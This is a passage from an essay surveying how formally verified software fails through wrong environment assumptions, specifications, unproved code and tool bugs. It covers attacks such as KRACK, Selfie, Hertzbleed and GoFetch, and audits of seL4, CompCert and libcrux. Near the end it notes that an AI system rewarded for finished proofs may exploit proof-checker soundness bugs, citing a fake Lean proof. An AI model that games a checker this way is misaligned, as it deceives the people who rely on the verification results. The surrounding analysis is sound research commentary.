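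4. The client installs the same key a second time and resets its packet number, so its next packets reuse old numbers.

The attacker never learns the session key or the Wi-Fi password, so the theorem about the handshake remains true. But the attacker can decrypt some of the client's data, replay old packets to it and, with some encryption options, forge packets. Some Linux and Android devices were more vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key when the message was repeated. Windows and iOS 10 escaped the attack on the four-way handshake but were vulnerable to a related one on broadcast messages.

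In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled that somebody at his PhD defence in July 2016 had asked whether WPA2 was secure. He had thought so, because there had been no attacks in 14 years and the protocol was "proven secure". In his slides, he lists two limits of those proofs: nobody had proved its parts secure in combination, and the proofs did not model retransmissions.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reached a similar diagnosis in *Falling through the KRACKs*. People had closely examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had examined them together. Green blamed the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the Wi-Fi standard, for writing it in private meetings and making it hard for outside researchers to obtain. The standard also lacked a formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode.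 Green thought the combined system was nearly too complex to analyse by hand and wanted machine-checked proofs tied to the source code.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, published by Galois, a company that works on formal verification, defended the original proofs. Galois argued that they were still valid because they had never covered the behaviour that KRACK exploits. The next researcher can use a well-described proof to see which areas are free of a certain kind of problem, and so where to look instead. Galois also admitted that verification researchers are tempted to oversell, with claims such as "we have proved this protocol secure".

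Galois was right about the logic, but its account is less convincing as a description of how people used the proofs. Twelve years passed between the handshake proof and the attack, and even Vanhoef, a Wi-Fi security expert, had taken the proofs as a reason for confidence in WPA2 as a whole.

The first repairs to the standard did not prevent all key reinstallations. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens searched the whole standard for places where a device installs a key and found two more vulnerable handshakes. They also bypassed the official countermeasure with a power-saving feature that can also deliver keys. Their attack lets the client install a new group key, which protects broadcast messages, and then tricks the client into reinstalling an older one. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was "harder than expected" and recommended a formal model of the standard.

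*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) covers both handshakes, the power-saving feature and the encryption in a single model. Earlier models of this kind had usually assumed perfect cryptography, in which reusing a packet number does no harm. This model lets the attacker exploit reuse, and without countermeasures it reproduces the KRACK attacks. The paper proves that, with certain countermeasures from Vanhoef and Piessens, the session and group keys stay secret and the handshake correctly identifies both sides.

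Reproducing a known attack is a useful way to validate a model. A model of the old WPA2 that failed to reproduce KRACK would clearly be missing something, but reproducing the attack doesn't prove that a model includes everything relevant.

Formal analysis has since found further flaws in parts of Wi-Fi that the 2005 proof did not cover. *Segment-Based Formal Verification of WiFi Fragmentation and Power Save Mode* (2023) checked 68 properties and found problems affecting 14 of 17 commercial devices. WPA3, the successor to WPA2, requires a different handshake. *What a Mesh* (2026) reports the first formal verification of that handshake, which exposed previously unrecognised vulnerabilities in the specification.

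### Selfie

TLS 1.3 had a much better start than Wi-Fi because researchers proved theorems about it while its designers were still writing it, and some of their findings changed the design. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) still presented an attack on the protocol.

TLS usually identifies a web server by its certificate, but two computers can instead use a secret key they were given in advance. Each computer treats any message protected with this key as coming from the other. This assumption fails if the same computer can act as both client and server. Suppose A and B share a key, and A opens a connection to B. An attacker intercepts A's messages and sends them back to A, whose server program answers them correctly because it holds the key. A is then connected to itself but treats the connection as one to B. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

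Nadim Kobeissi, who had co-written one of the TLS proofs, replied in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019). He accepted that the attack was valid but thought it mattered little in practice, because a client that talks to itself will normally receive nonsense and give up. The researchers had concentrated on preventing a series of much more serious attacks on earlier versions of TLS, some of which had compromised whole sessions. Kobeissi added that they had stated the scope of every proof and had not claimed that any of them excluded an attack like Selfie.

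Kobeissi also explained how his own team had missed Selfie. One of their models counted authentication as correct whenever both sides were legitimate holders of the key, even if they were the same client. The other model gave each key to exactly one client and one server. This protected the model against Selfie, but in Kobeissi's words, that protection "did not exist in the actual TLS 1.3 specification".

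Kobeissi was probably right about the harm in most cases, and it was sensible to deal with the worst attacks first. But Drucker and Gueron were considering peer-to-peer networks, where every machine is both client and server and a reflected message may make sense. For example, two backup machines, A and B, might hold copies of the same files. If A tells B to delete its copy and an attacker reflects the command back to A, A deletes its own copy and believes that B has complied. Kobeissi also weakened his point about scope when he described his second model, because he called the extra protection inadvertent.

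Drucker and Gueron extended one of the existing models to include the missing assumption about who holds a key. They also recommended either using such keys only together with certificates or sharing each key between only one client and one server. Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, then tested whether an automated tool could have found the attack. The tool found it and verified two proposed repairs, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

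### Why an attacker makes a wrong model worse

A false assumption about physics does harm only when the conditions that violate it happen to occur. On Qantas flight 72, for example, one unit's false readings caused harm only because they arrived in an unlucky pattern. An attacker can create the harmful conditions deliberately, making harm to a chosen victim almost certain.

The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi shows the difference between accidental and deliberate message loss. Wi-Fi messages often get lost, so the standard includes retransmission. Clients had probably been reinstalling keys for years whenever interference destroyed the fourth message of the handshake. This did little harm, because someone has to record the packets and compare them to exploit the reinstallation. An attacker can block the fourth message every time and be ready to record what follows. When people thought the attack too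 difficult, Vanhoef replied that someone needs to write the script only once.

Repetition also makes low odds less reassuring. The 32-bit attack on OpenSSH succeeded once in 262,144 attempts, but an attacker who can make n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 2⁻¹⁸)ⁿ,

which is about 63% when n is 262,144. Safety engineers can accept a rare failure if nobody is trying to cause it. Here an attacker's patience and the victim's willingness to reconnect determine how often it happens.

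An attacker can also respond to repairs. After the Ariane 5 inquiry, engineers could correct the software without worrying that someone would look for another variable to overflow. But Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed Wi-Fi's official countermeasure within about a year by combining it with a feature that nobody had thought relevant.

Years without a known attack are therefore weak evidence for an assumption about attackers, because a flaw may have gone unnoticed, or someone may have found one and kept it secret. The Needham–Schroeder protocol went 17 years without a published attack, and WPA2 went about 14. In the level-crossing example, by contrast, years without an accident could at least show that trains had stayed below the true limit of 50 m/s.

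It helps to assume a very powerful attacker, as Dolev and Yao did, but a model that oversimplifies the honest devices can still miss attacks on them. The attackers in KRACK, Terrapin and Selfie only blocked, inserted, replayed or redirected messages, all of which Dolev and Yao's attacker can do. The models were wrong about the honest devices, which reinstalled keys (KRACK), carried old message counts into encrypted connections (Terrapin) and answered their own messages (Selfie).

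The same kind of search can also improve a model if the people doing it publish what they find. Lowe, Vanhoef and the others named here published their findings, usually with a fix. Automated tools make the search faster, but they cover only behaviour included in the model. Private searches are harder to count. In December 2017, two months after KRACK became public, Vanhoef said some people were already writing attack scripts privately.

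## Audits that looked for bugs in verified software

Accident reports and published attacks start from a failure, so they leave out verified systems that had nothing wrong with them. A few researchers have instead picked verified programs, searched them for bugs and published what they found, including which parts seemed to have no bugs.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are intricate, and programmers often get them wrong. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems with machine-checked proofs that their servers keep the copies consistent. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems. They read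 the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that reorders and duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and produces spurious errors, all of which the operating system permits.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs. Eleven involved the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. None was in the protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for bugs there.

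One of Chapar's bugs came from a false assumption about the network. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. The researchers broke this guarantee as follows:

1. One client stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Another client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers a duplicate of the old "NA" update to a server.
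4. The server checks whether it has already applied everything that this update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again and overwrites "Request".
5. A third client reads "Reply", looks for the request and finds "NA".

The published algorithm behind Chapar assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent their updates over UDP, an Internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. Chapar never resent a lost packet, so the receiving server's clients would never see that update or any later one that depended on it.

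Verdi's developers made a similar mistake when they treated a series of disk operations as if it either happened completely or not at all. After every 1,000 events, a Verdi server saves a snapshot of its data and empties its log of recent events. The unproved code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. If the server crashed between the two steps, it lost the data.

In another Verdi bug, a restarting server treated any operating system error on opening its snapshot as meaning that no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail because the computer is briefly short of memory or has too many files open. In the researchers' test, the server then answered clients as though nothing had happened before the crash, and gave no warning.

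Only one of the eleven bugs appeared in code generated from the proved part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server called a function that listed the missing entries. The function calls itself once per entry, and each call uses some stack memory, so the server running it ran out and crashed. The logic was right and would have worked on a computer with unlimited memory. In principle, a recovering server could crash all the others in turn this way.

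The IronFleet specification had a gap that its developers did not consider a bug. IronFleet servers recognise duplicate requests and carry out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code to say so. The gap would still matter to a programmer building a payment service on IronFleet, because the proof does not guarantee that a customer is charged only once.

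The worst tool error came from two small faults in IronFleet's software. Its package included a theorem prover with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The build tool then stopped reading the verifier's output at a line that reported no errors, before the line about the crash, so it reported every program as passing, even one that asserted a falsehood. This bug was outside the part of the verifier that checks proofs, and so was a second serious bug, in which interrupting the verifier made it report success.

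### Were the proofs worth it?

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. They counted 555 significant bugs, 12 of them in protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug.

This supports the proofs, but less strongly than a count of 12 to 0 would imply. The unverified systems had many users to report problems and up to 374,000 lines of code. LogCabin, which implements the same protocol as Verdi in 27,000 lines, had one protocol bug in the year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because they searched the verified systems by hand but relied on other people's reports for the unverified ones. Still, their search took eight months of expert work, which is a harder test than most research software gets.

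In the verified systems, the connecting code and other interface parts typically came to a few hundred lines but accounted for nearly all the bugs. IronFleet had the least unproved code and no bugs in its connecting code. The researchers turned their methods into a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, mostly by testing the connecting code separately from the proved program.

### CompCert

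Compilers translate programs into machine instructions, and a compiler bug can quietly break a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that if CompCert produces an output and the C program has no undefined behavior, the output behaves as the C program should.

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested this claim in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. They tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues. kirancodes recalls that Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end,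 which reads the C program, but none in the optimisation steps that CompCert's developers had proved correct. After the developers fixed the bugs, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

Two of the CompCert bugs came from its model of the hardware. On PowerPC processors, CompCert produced an instruction that moved the stack by 44,432 bytes. The real instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so it cannot go beyond 32,768 in that direction, but the model in the proof had no such limit. The proof was correct for the model, but it covered an instruction that the processor does not have. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so the build failed instead of producing a faulty program.

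Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's trusted computing base piece by piece to see where such errors could still get in. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant Coq, which converts the code into another language, OCaml, so that it can run. Some parts exist only in OCaml, and the Coq proofs refer to them by name. This is safe only if the OCaml code behaves as Coq's logic requires. For example, a Coq function always returns the same value for the same input, so two identical calls provably give equal results, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a different number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé wrote a short program of this kind, proved that a comparison in it is always true, and explained why it comes out false when the program runs.

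Monniaux and Boulmé did not find this mistake in CompCert, whose developers avoid assumptions about what the OCaml functions return and treat the results as untrusted hints that other code may check. The two were also not very worried about Coq itself, although people find about one critical bug in it a year. They thought a compiler developer was very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, in just the way needed to justify a faulty optimisation, and then miss the fault in testing. They considered it hard to correctly model processor instructions and the conventions for calling other code, which fits the PowerPC bugs.

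### A file system that lost data

FSCQ is a file system from MIT with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly after a crash. In 2018, Jayashree Mohan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested it along with several ordinary Linux file systems. Their tools ran short sequences of file operations, simulated a crash after each request to save data, and checked what was left. They found ten new bugs in Linux file systems and one in FSCQ. The FSCQ bug meant that a crash could destroy data written to a file even after the program had called `fdatasync`, the standard request to put a file's data safely on disk.

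FSCQ's developers traced the loss to an optimisation in the unproved code that connects the file system, which runs in Haskell, to the rest of the computer. Their theorem was still true, but users did not get correct recovery after a crash, which was the reason to use FSCQ.

### libcrux and "verification theatre"

Bugs are easy to find in research prototypes because few people maintain them. Libcrux, a cryptographic library that Cryspen develops and the messaging service Signal uses, is closer to a product. In 2026 it was the subject of an unusually bitter argument about what "verified" means.

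*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related Cryspen library. Kobeissi placed nine of them in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. He had earlier defended the TLS 1.3 proofs against criticism over the Selfie attack. Some details come from posts by the company he runs, Symbolic Software, including *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). The posts refer to Cryspen as "CE Labs".

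| Fault in unproved code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Versions of libcrux for different processors disagreed about byte order | Signal's post-quantum ratchet failed to decrypt some messages |
| A substitute for a missing processor instruction passed on the wrong arguments | The same starting value gave different keys on different computers |
| hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting of zeros | An attacker could send a special public key and then predict the secret |
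| A message counter in hpke-rs had only 32 bits | After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter starts again at zero |
| A wrapper crashed when decryption reported an error | One malformed message could stop the program |
| Two checks required by the standard for ML-DSA signatures were missing or had no effect | The library could accept signatures it should reject |
| P-256 signatures had a second valid form | Systems that expect one form, such as Bitcoin, can be confused |
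| Key generation fixed five bits of the random seed too early | The seed had 251 random bits instead of 256 |

The byte-order bug did the most visible damage. Signal's post-quantum ratchet keeps replacing the keys that protect a conversation, using methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A computer can store a number with its largest or smallest part first. If one version of a program stores the number 1 in two bytes and another version reads those bytes in the opposite order, the second version gets 256. Two phones whose keys differ in byte order can't read each other's messages, even if both versions do their arithmetic correctly.

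Processor-specific code caused other problems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported the bug in the second row in November 2025, after getting different keys from an Ampere server and a Mac. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* describes how a version for processors with AVX2 instructions mishandled an edge case in which it should have rejected a signature.

The counter bug could have done more harm if anyone had sent enough messages. Encryption in hpke-rs needs a new number for every message, and an attacker can exploit a repeated number much as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. In test builds, a Rust program stops when a counter overflows, but in the builds people install, the counter silently returns to zero. By contrast, losing five random bits out of 256 makes no practical difference, so the term "vulnerability" overstates the severity of some of the thirteen.

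### Which bugs were inside the boundary?

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged several recent bugs, including one he had introduced himself. Testing missed that one because the test machines were modern enough that they never ran the faulty substitute code. He explained that Cryspen had not yet verified all of libcrux and that the library was still in pre-release. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

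Bhargavan supported this with the record of HACL\*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code in C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for example in how it handled byte order on computers that the developers had not tested.

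Kobeissi took Bhargavan's sentence as a challenge. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys.

- The specification for decompression had the rounding error mentioned earlier, the misplaced constant 1,664, which in one setting turned 0 into 832.
- The specification for encryption left out a conversion step. It added numbers in two incompatible forms, roughly like adding a sound's frequencies to its volume at each moment.
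- A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

The post slightly overstates the decompression error by claiming that every input gives a wrong result in all five settings. In the setting that divides by 2,048, an input of 0 gives 1,664/2,048, which rounds down to the correct result, 0. The error is still real, and it had been in the specification since August 2024.

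None of these three errors made libcrux compute a wrong answer. The Rust code was right in both places where the specification was wrong, and nobody had proved that the two matched. The build files listed the relevant module among those that the checker should accept without proof. By default, the build also skipped the slow module containing the false lemma, and Symbolic Software found no setting in the project that would have turned the check on. Yet Cryspen's status table marked both modules as proved correct. Bhargavan's reply had said that every proposed change must "reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it.

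Whether Bhargavan was right depends on what "verified code" means. If it means code whose proofs a computer has checked, these modules did not qualify and he was right, but Cryspen's table gave users false information. If the table was right about which code was verified, that code contained a false lemma and two wrong specifications, and his statement is hard to defend. Kobeissi calls this kind of gap between claimed and actual verification "verification theatre".

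The fourth error in the proofs concerned multiplication in ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. The developers had assumed the behaviour of certain AVX2 instructions without proving it, and the specification of one multiplication was wrong, so the proofs that relied on it did not show that the code was correct.

Kobeissi has interests of his own. His company publishes cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. The company also fell out with Cryspen. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen closed four fixes that Kobeissi's company had proposed, blocked its account and accused it of bad faith, then adopted the fixes a few days later. This is one side's version, but the bugs existed whether or not it is accurate, and Cryspen fixed several of them. Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with two fixes in its security advisory for hpke-rs, and its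 advisory for three libcrux packages credits him with another.

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure there. The organisations differed in how they handled these failures, specifically in two practices that require no new mathematics: writing down exactly what the proofs covered, and having computers rerun the proofs after each change.

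### When the proved model is not the program

Another of Kobeissi's papers, *The Verification Facade*, looks at hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust programs into F\*, the language it uses for proofs. According to Symbolic Software's summary of the paper, he wrote five small cryptographic programs to test whether the translation keeps the program's meaning.

For example, in the translated version, adding two numbers whose sum is too large stops the program. In a Rust program built for release, the result wraps around and the program continues with a wrong number. A proof about the translated version does not cover this case. The counter bug in hpke-rs involved the same difference.

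Another program sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line tells the proof checker, F\*, to assume that the bit is clear. The Rust compiler ignores that line. F\* accepts it and then has two contradictory statements, from which it can prove anything. It reported that it had checked everything successfully.

Kobeissi wrote the faulty lines on purpose, so these programs are not evidence that Cryspen's libraries contain such mistakes. They do show that a reviewer needs to search for every assumption in the source code before trusting a successful check. Kobeissi also found that hax provides real verification for simpler programs, with loops of fixed length and clear limits on every number.

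Google DeepMind has removed the translation step for part of Signal's software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code for Signal's library, including the code for the ratchet that the byte-order bug had affected. These proofs do not depend on a compiler or on a tool like hax. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, made up of specifications and a description of how 64-bit ARM processors behave. An auditor would start with those 26,000 lines. If the description of the processor had a mistake like CompCert's missing 16-bit limit, every proof that used the description could be valid and still be wrong about how the code behaves on a phone.

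### AI auditors and the proof checker

AI has also reduced the labor that audits require. Over a weekend in April 2026, kirancodes used an AI agent, Claude, to test lean-zip, a compression library that other AI agents had written and verified. kirancodes first deleted the theorems and documentation, reasoning that the agent might stop early if the files showed that the program had been proved correct. Claude ran sixteen testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. The test exposed a memory error beneath the library but none in the library's own code.

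It did find two bugs elsewhere, both with a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives an enormous size for the data inside. The part of lean-zip that reads file headers had no proofs, and it tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, which crashed the program. The largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, triggered the memory error in Lean's runtime system. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, which overflows a 64-bit number and leaves 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them.

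The tests found no problems in the rest of lean-zip, partly because the Lean language prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not. They mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so they were a weak check on the central theorem, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the core of any verifier, but the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture in 2026 exploited one in Lean's core, or kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains how it worked. Lean can extract a field from a data structure, and in some definitions the kernel failed to check that the structure was of the right type. By combining this with two expressions that the kernel treated as identical because they had the same hash (a short numerical fingerprint), an attacker could prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof used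 no unproved assumptions. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, had also accepted the Collatz proof.

This weakens Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about proof assistants, which relied on people not trying to exploit the bugs. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs may try anything the checker accepts. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

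### How many were false assumptions about the environment?

The audits reported 43 bugs in total. This count excludes Kobeissi's demonstration programs and the Lean kernel bug, which came to light through a published fake proof rather than an audit. The table sorts the bugs by cause. A bug counts as a wrong environment assumption if it came from a false belief about something outside the project's own code, such as the network, disk, processor, available memory or user input.

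| Software | Wrong environment assumption | Wrong specification | Unproved code | Tool error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| CompCert (2011) | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| FSCQ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 5 | 21 | 4 | 43 |

By this count, 13 of the 43 bugs, or 30%, came from wrong environment assumptions. Some of the classifications are debatable. The nine CompCert bugs under "unproved code" are simply those left after setting aside the two PowerPC bugs, and the false lemma in libcrux is listed as a tool error because the build never checked it. Most of the wrong environment assumptions were also mistakes in unproved code, since that is where a program deals with networks and disks. If the bugs were sorted by location instead of cause, only the stack overflow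 in Verdi and the two PowerPC bugs would stay in the table's first column, and the share would fall to 7%.

Wrong environment assumptions caused 11 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems but none of the 13 in the cryptographic libraries. A cryptographic library mostly does arithmetic, while a distributed system must handle crashes, lost packets and full disks. This suggests that the environment model matters more when a verified program interacts more with the outside world, though the sample is too small to establish a trend.

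The 30% figure is also not an estimate for verified software in general, because most of these programs were research prototypes or early releases, and the auditors chose them. The auditors also looked hardest where they expected to find bugs, usually in the connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues excluded operating system and hardware bugs from their study, and they note that their focus on source code and specifications may under-represent faults elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

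The environment was also unusually easy to check in these audits. Auditors could read in the UDP documentation that packets can arrive twice, and they could test this by sending a packet twice. Runway documentation would not have revealed the Warsaw landing problem, and a tester with only a copy of the code can't produce a crosswind. Checking assumptions about a processor against its documentation also works only if the processor behaves as documented.

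## Laboratory attacks through hardware and rounding error

A processor can do everything its manual describes and still undermine a proof. Manuals specify what each instruction computes but give little information about how long it takes or how much power it uses. Researchers have used timing and power use to extract secrets from carefully written code. They have also used rounding errors to fool programs that verify neural networks. All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers attacked their own computers and networks.

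### seL4 and time

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its proofs show that the C code follows its specification, that programs cannot change data without permission, and that secrets do not leak from one program to another. For some processors the proofs extend to the compiled binary, so users need not trust the compiler.

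seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, along with roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must also work as modelled, so a cosmic ray that changes memory voids the guarantee. The proof about secrets needs one more assumption, that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers add, "We know this not to be the case."

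The proof depends on an assumption that its developers call false, so taken literally it would establish nothing about a real chip. The developers claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. These channels include every place inside the kernel where one program could leave a value for another to read. They do not include timing, because the verification method "has no concept of time" (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019).

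Two programs with no shared memory can communicate through timing if they share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a program called Trojan has access to a secret bit and is designed to pass it to a program called Spy.

1. Spy reads some of its own memory, which fills part of the cache.
2. The kernel switches to Trojan. If the bit is 1, Trojan reads memory that competes for the same part of the cache and pushes Spy's data out. If the bit is 0, it does nothing.
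3. The kernel switches back, and Spy times how long its own data take to load. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Trojan has touched only its own memory, and the kernel has followed its specification throughout.

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, showed that secrets can leak without a Trojan. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and doing that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache. A Spectre attacker manipulates the guesses so that an honest program briefly reads a secret and leaves a trace that depends on it. Meltdown similarly exploited a delay on some processors to read the kernel's own memory before the permission check took effect. seL4's model cannot represent either leak because it assumes that discarded work has no effects and that no program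 can measure time. The developers had excluded fine-grained timing when they published the proof about secrets in 2013, so their claim remained accurate, but the proof gave no protection against Spectre.

### Time protection

In *Time Protection* (2018), Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and two colleagues proposed that kernels should isolate programs in time as well as in memory. They built a version into seL4 and measured how well it worked on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs, so that no program can push out another's data. It cannot divide the smallest caches and other components inside each processor core, so it resets them whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the length of the switch could also leak information.

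The processors limited how well this worked. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, recalls that the x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for resetting many of these components, and that some timing channels were impossible to close. On x86, the kernel could not empty the smallest cache without also emptying all the larger ones, which takes too long.

Sison's group at UNSW Sydney therefore wants a new contract between hardware and software. With ETH Zürich, the group has helped develop a processor with the missing features, based on the open RISC-V design. One instruction, `fence.t`, resets everything inside the core and waits until a set time. The group had also tried a software substitute that fills a cache with known data to push out the old contents. But proving that this works requires an exact model of how the cache chooses what to discard, which manufacturers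 would be reluctant to publish. An instruction that empties the cache is much easier to prove things about.

The proof has been slow. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalised time protection in a way that could connect to seL4's existing proofs. The team then planned to have seL4's abstract model record every memory address that the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on nothing changing at steps where the record now changed. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that more than 685 proofs still needed repair after the team had fixed others. The team switched to proving that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. In September 2026, this proof was still in progress for the abstract model, with the C code to follow.

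Adding time to the model also changes what effects an operation can have. Suppose a policy allows Spy to send data to Trojan through shared memory, but forbids any flow in the other direction. In a model without time, Trojan can safely read that memory, because reading changes nothing. On a real processor, reading can push data out of the cache, and Spy can detect this by timing its next access, so Trojan can send a message just by reading. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data between separate areas of memory, or by emptying the right part of the cache if the processor has an instruction for that.

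### Constant-time code

Cryptographers did not wait for kernels to solve the timing problem. They write *constant-time* code, in which a secret never determines which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. Verification researchers have turned this rule into a theorem. For a program P and any two secret keys k₁ and k₂, they prove

leak(P, k₁) = leak(P, k₂),

where "leak" is the list of branches the program takes and addresses it uses. The HACL\* library has proofs of this kind. The definition of "leak" is part of the environment model, since it assumes that nothing else about the computation reaches an attacker.

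Two attacks have shown that this list is too short. They targeted programs written to follow the rule but without machine-checked proofs. A proof that uses the same definition of "leak" would not have stopped either attack.

Hertzbleed exploits the way modern processors adjust their clock speed to limit power consumption. Power consumption depends slightly on the numbers being processed, so a processor may run at a different speed when it computes 2022 + 23823 than when it computes 2022 + 24436. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found in *Hertzbleed* (2022) that even the position of a single 1 within a number could make a detectable difference. They used this against SIKE, a proposed key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. They sent a server messages that made many thousands of operations use more or less power depending on whether a guess about one bit of the key was right.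 By timing the server's replies, they recovered the whole key over a network. Measuring power had previously required equipment beside the machine or special software access to it.

Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions of SIKE received protections that slowed them by 5% and 11%, according to Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). It is less clear how much other software is at risk. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues' follow-up, *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, described Hertzbleed as potentially "a fundamental break" in constant-time programming, but also called the channel noisy and hard to exploit.

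GoFetch breaks the rule about addresses more directly. Some processors have a prefetcher that looks through data in memory for values that resemble addresses, and loads whatever is stored at those addresses in case the program needs it soon. A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but this prefetcher may do so on its behalf. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker sends the program an input that will produce an address-like value during the calculation only if a guess about part of the key is right.
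2. If the value appears, the prefetcher treats it as an address and loads data into the cache.
3. The attacker detects the change in the cache by timing, and moves on to the next part of the key.

*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Apple processors. The researchers extracted keys from four kinds of cryptographic software, including the post-quantum methods Kyber and Dilithium, according to their website, also called *GoFetch*. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the victim's computer (SecurityWeek, *New ‘GoFetch’ Apple CPU Attack Exposes Crypto Keys*), so GoFetch is harder to use against a distant server than Hertzbleed is.

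The assumption about addresses was reasonable for processors without such a prefetcher. It became false when people ran the same code on newer chips, much as faster trains would invalidate the proof about the level crossing.

### Proofs over real numbers

For neural networks, the gap between the model and the actual system is in the arithmetic. Researchers often try to prove that an image classifier is *robust*, meaning that it gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of a given one. Most verifiers prove this for a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation to a floating-point number, which has a limited number of digits.

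Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, consecutive numbers are 2 apart, so the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of addition therefore matters:

(1 + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³ = 0, but 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) = 1.

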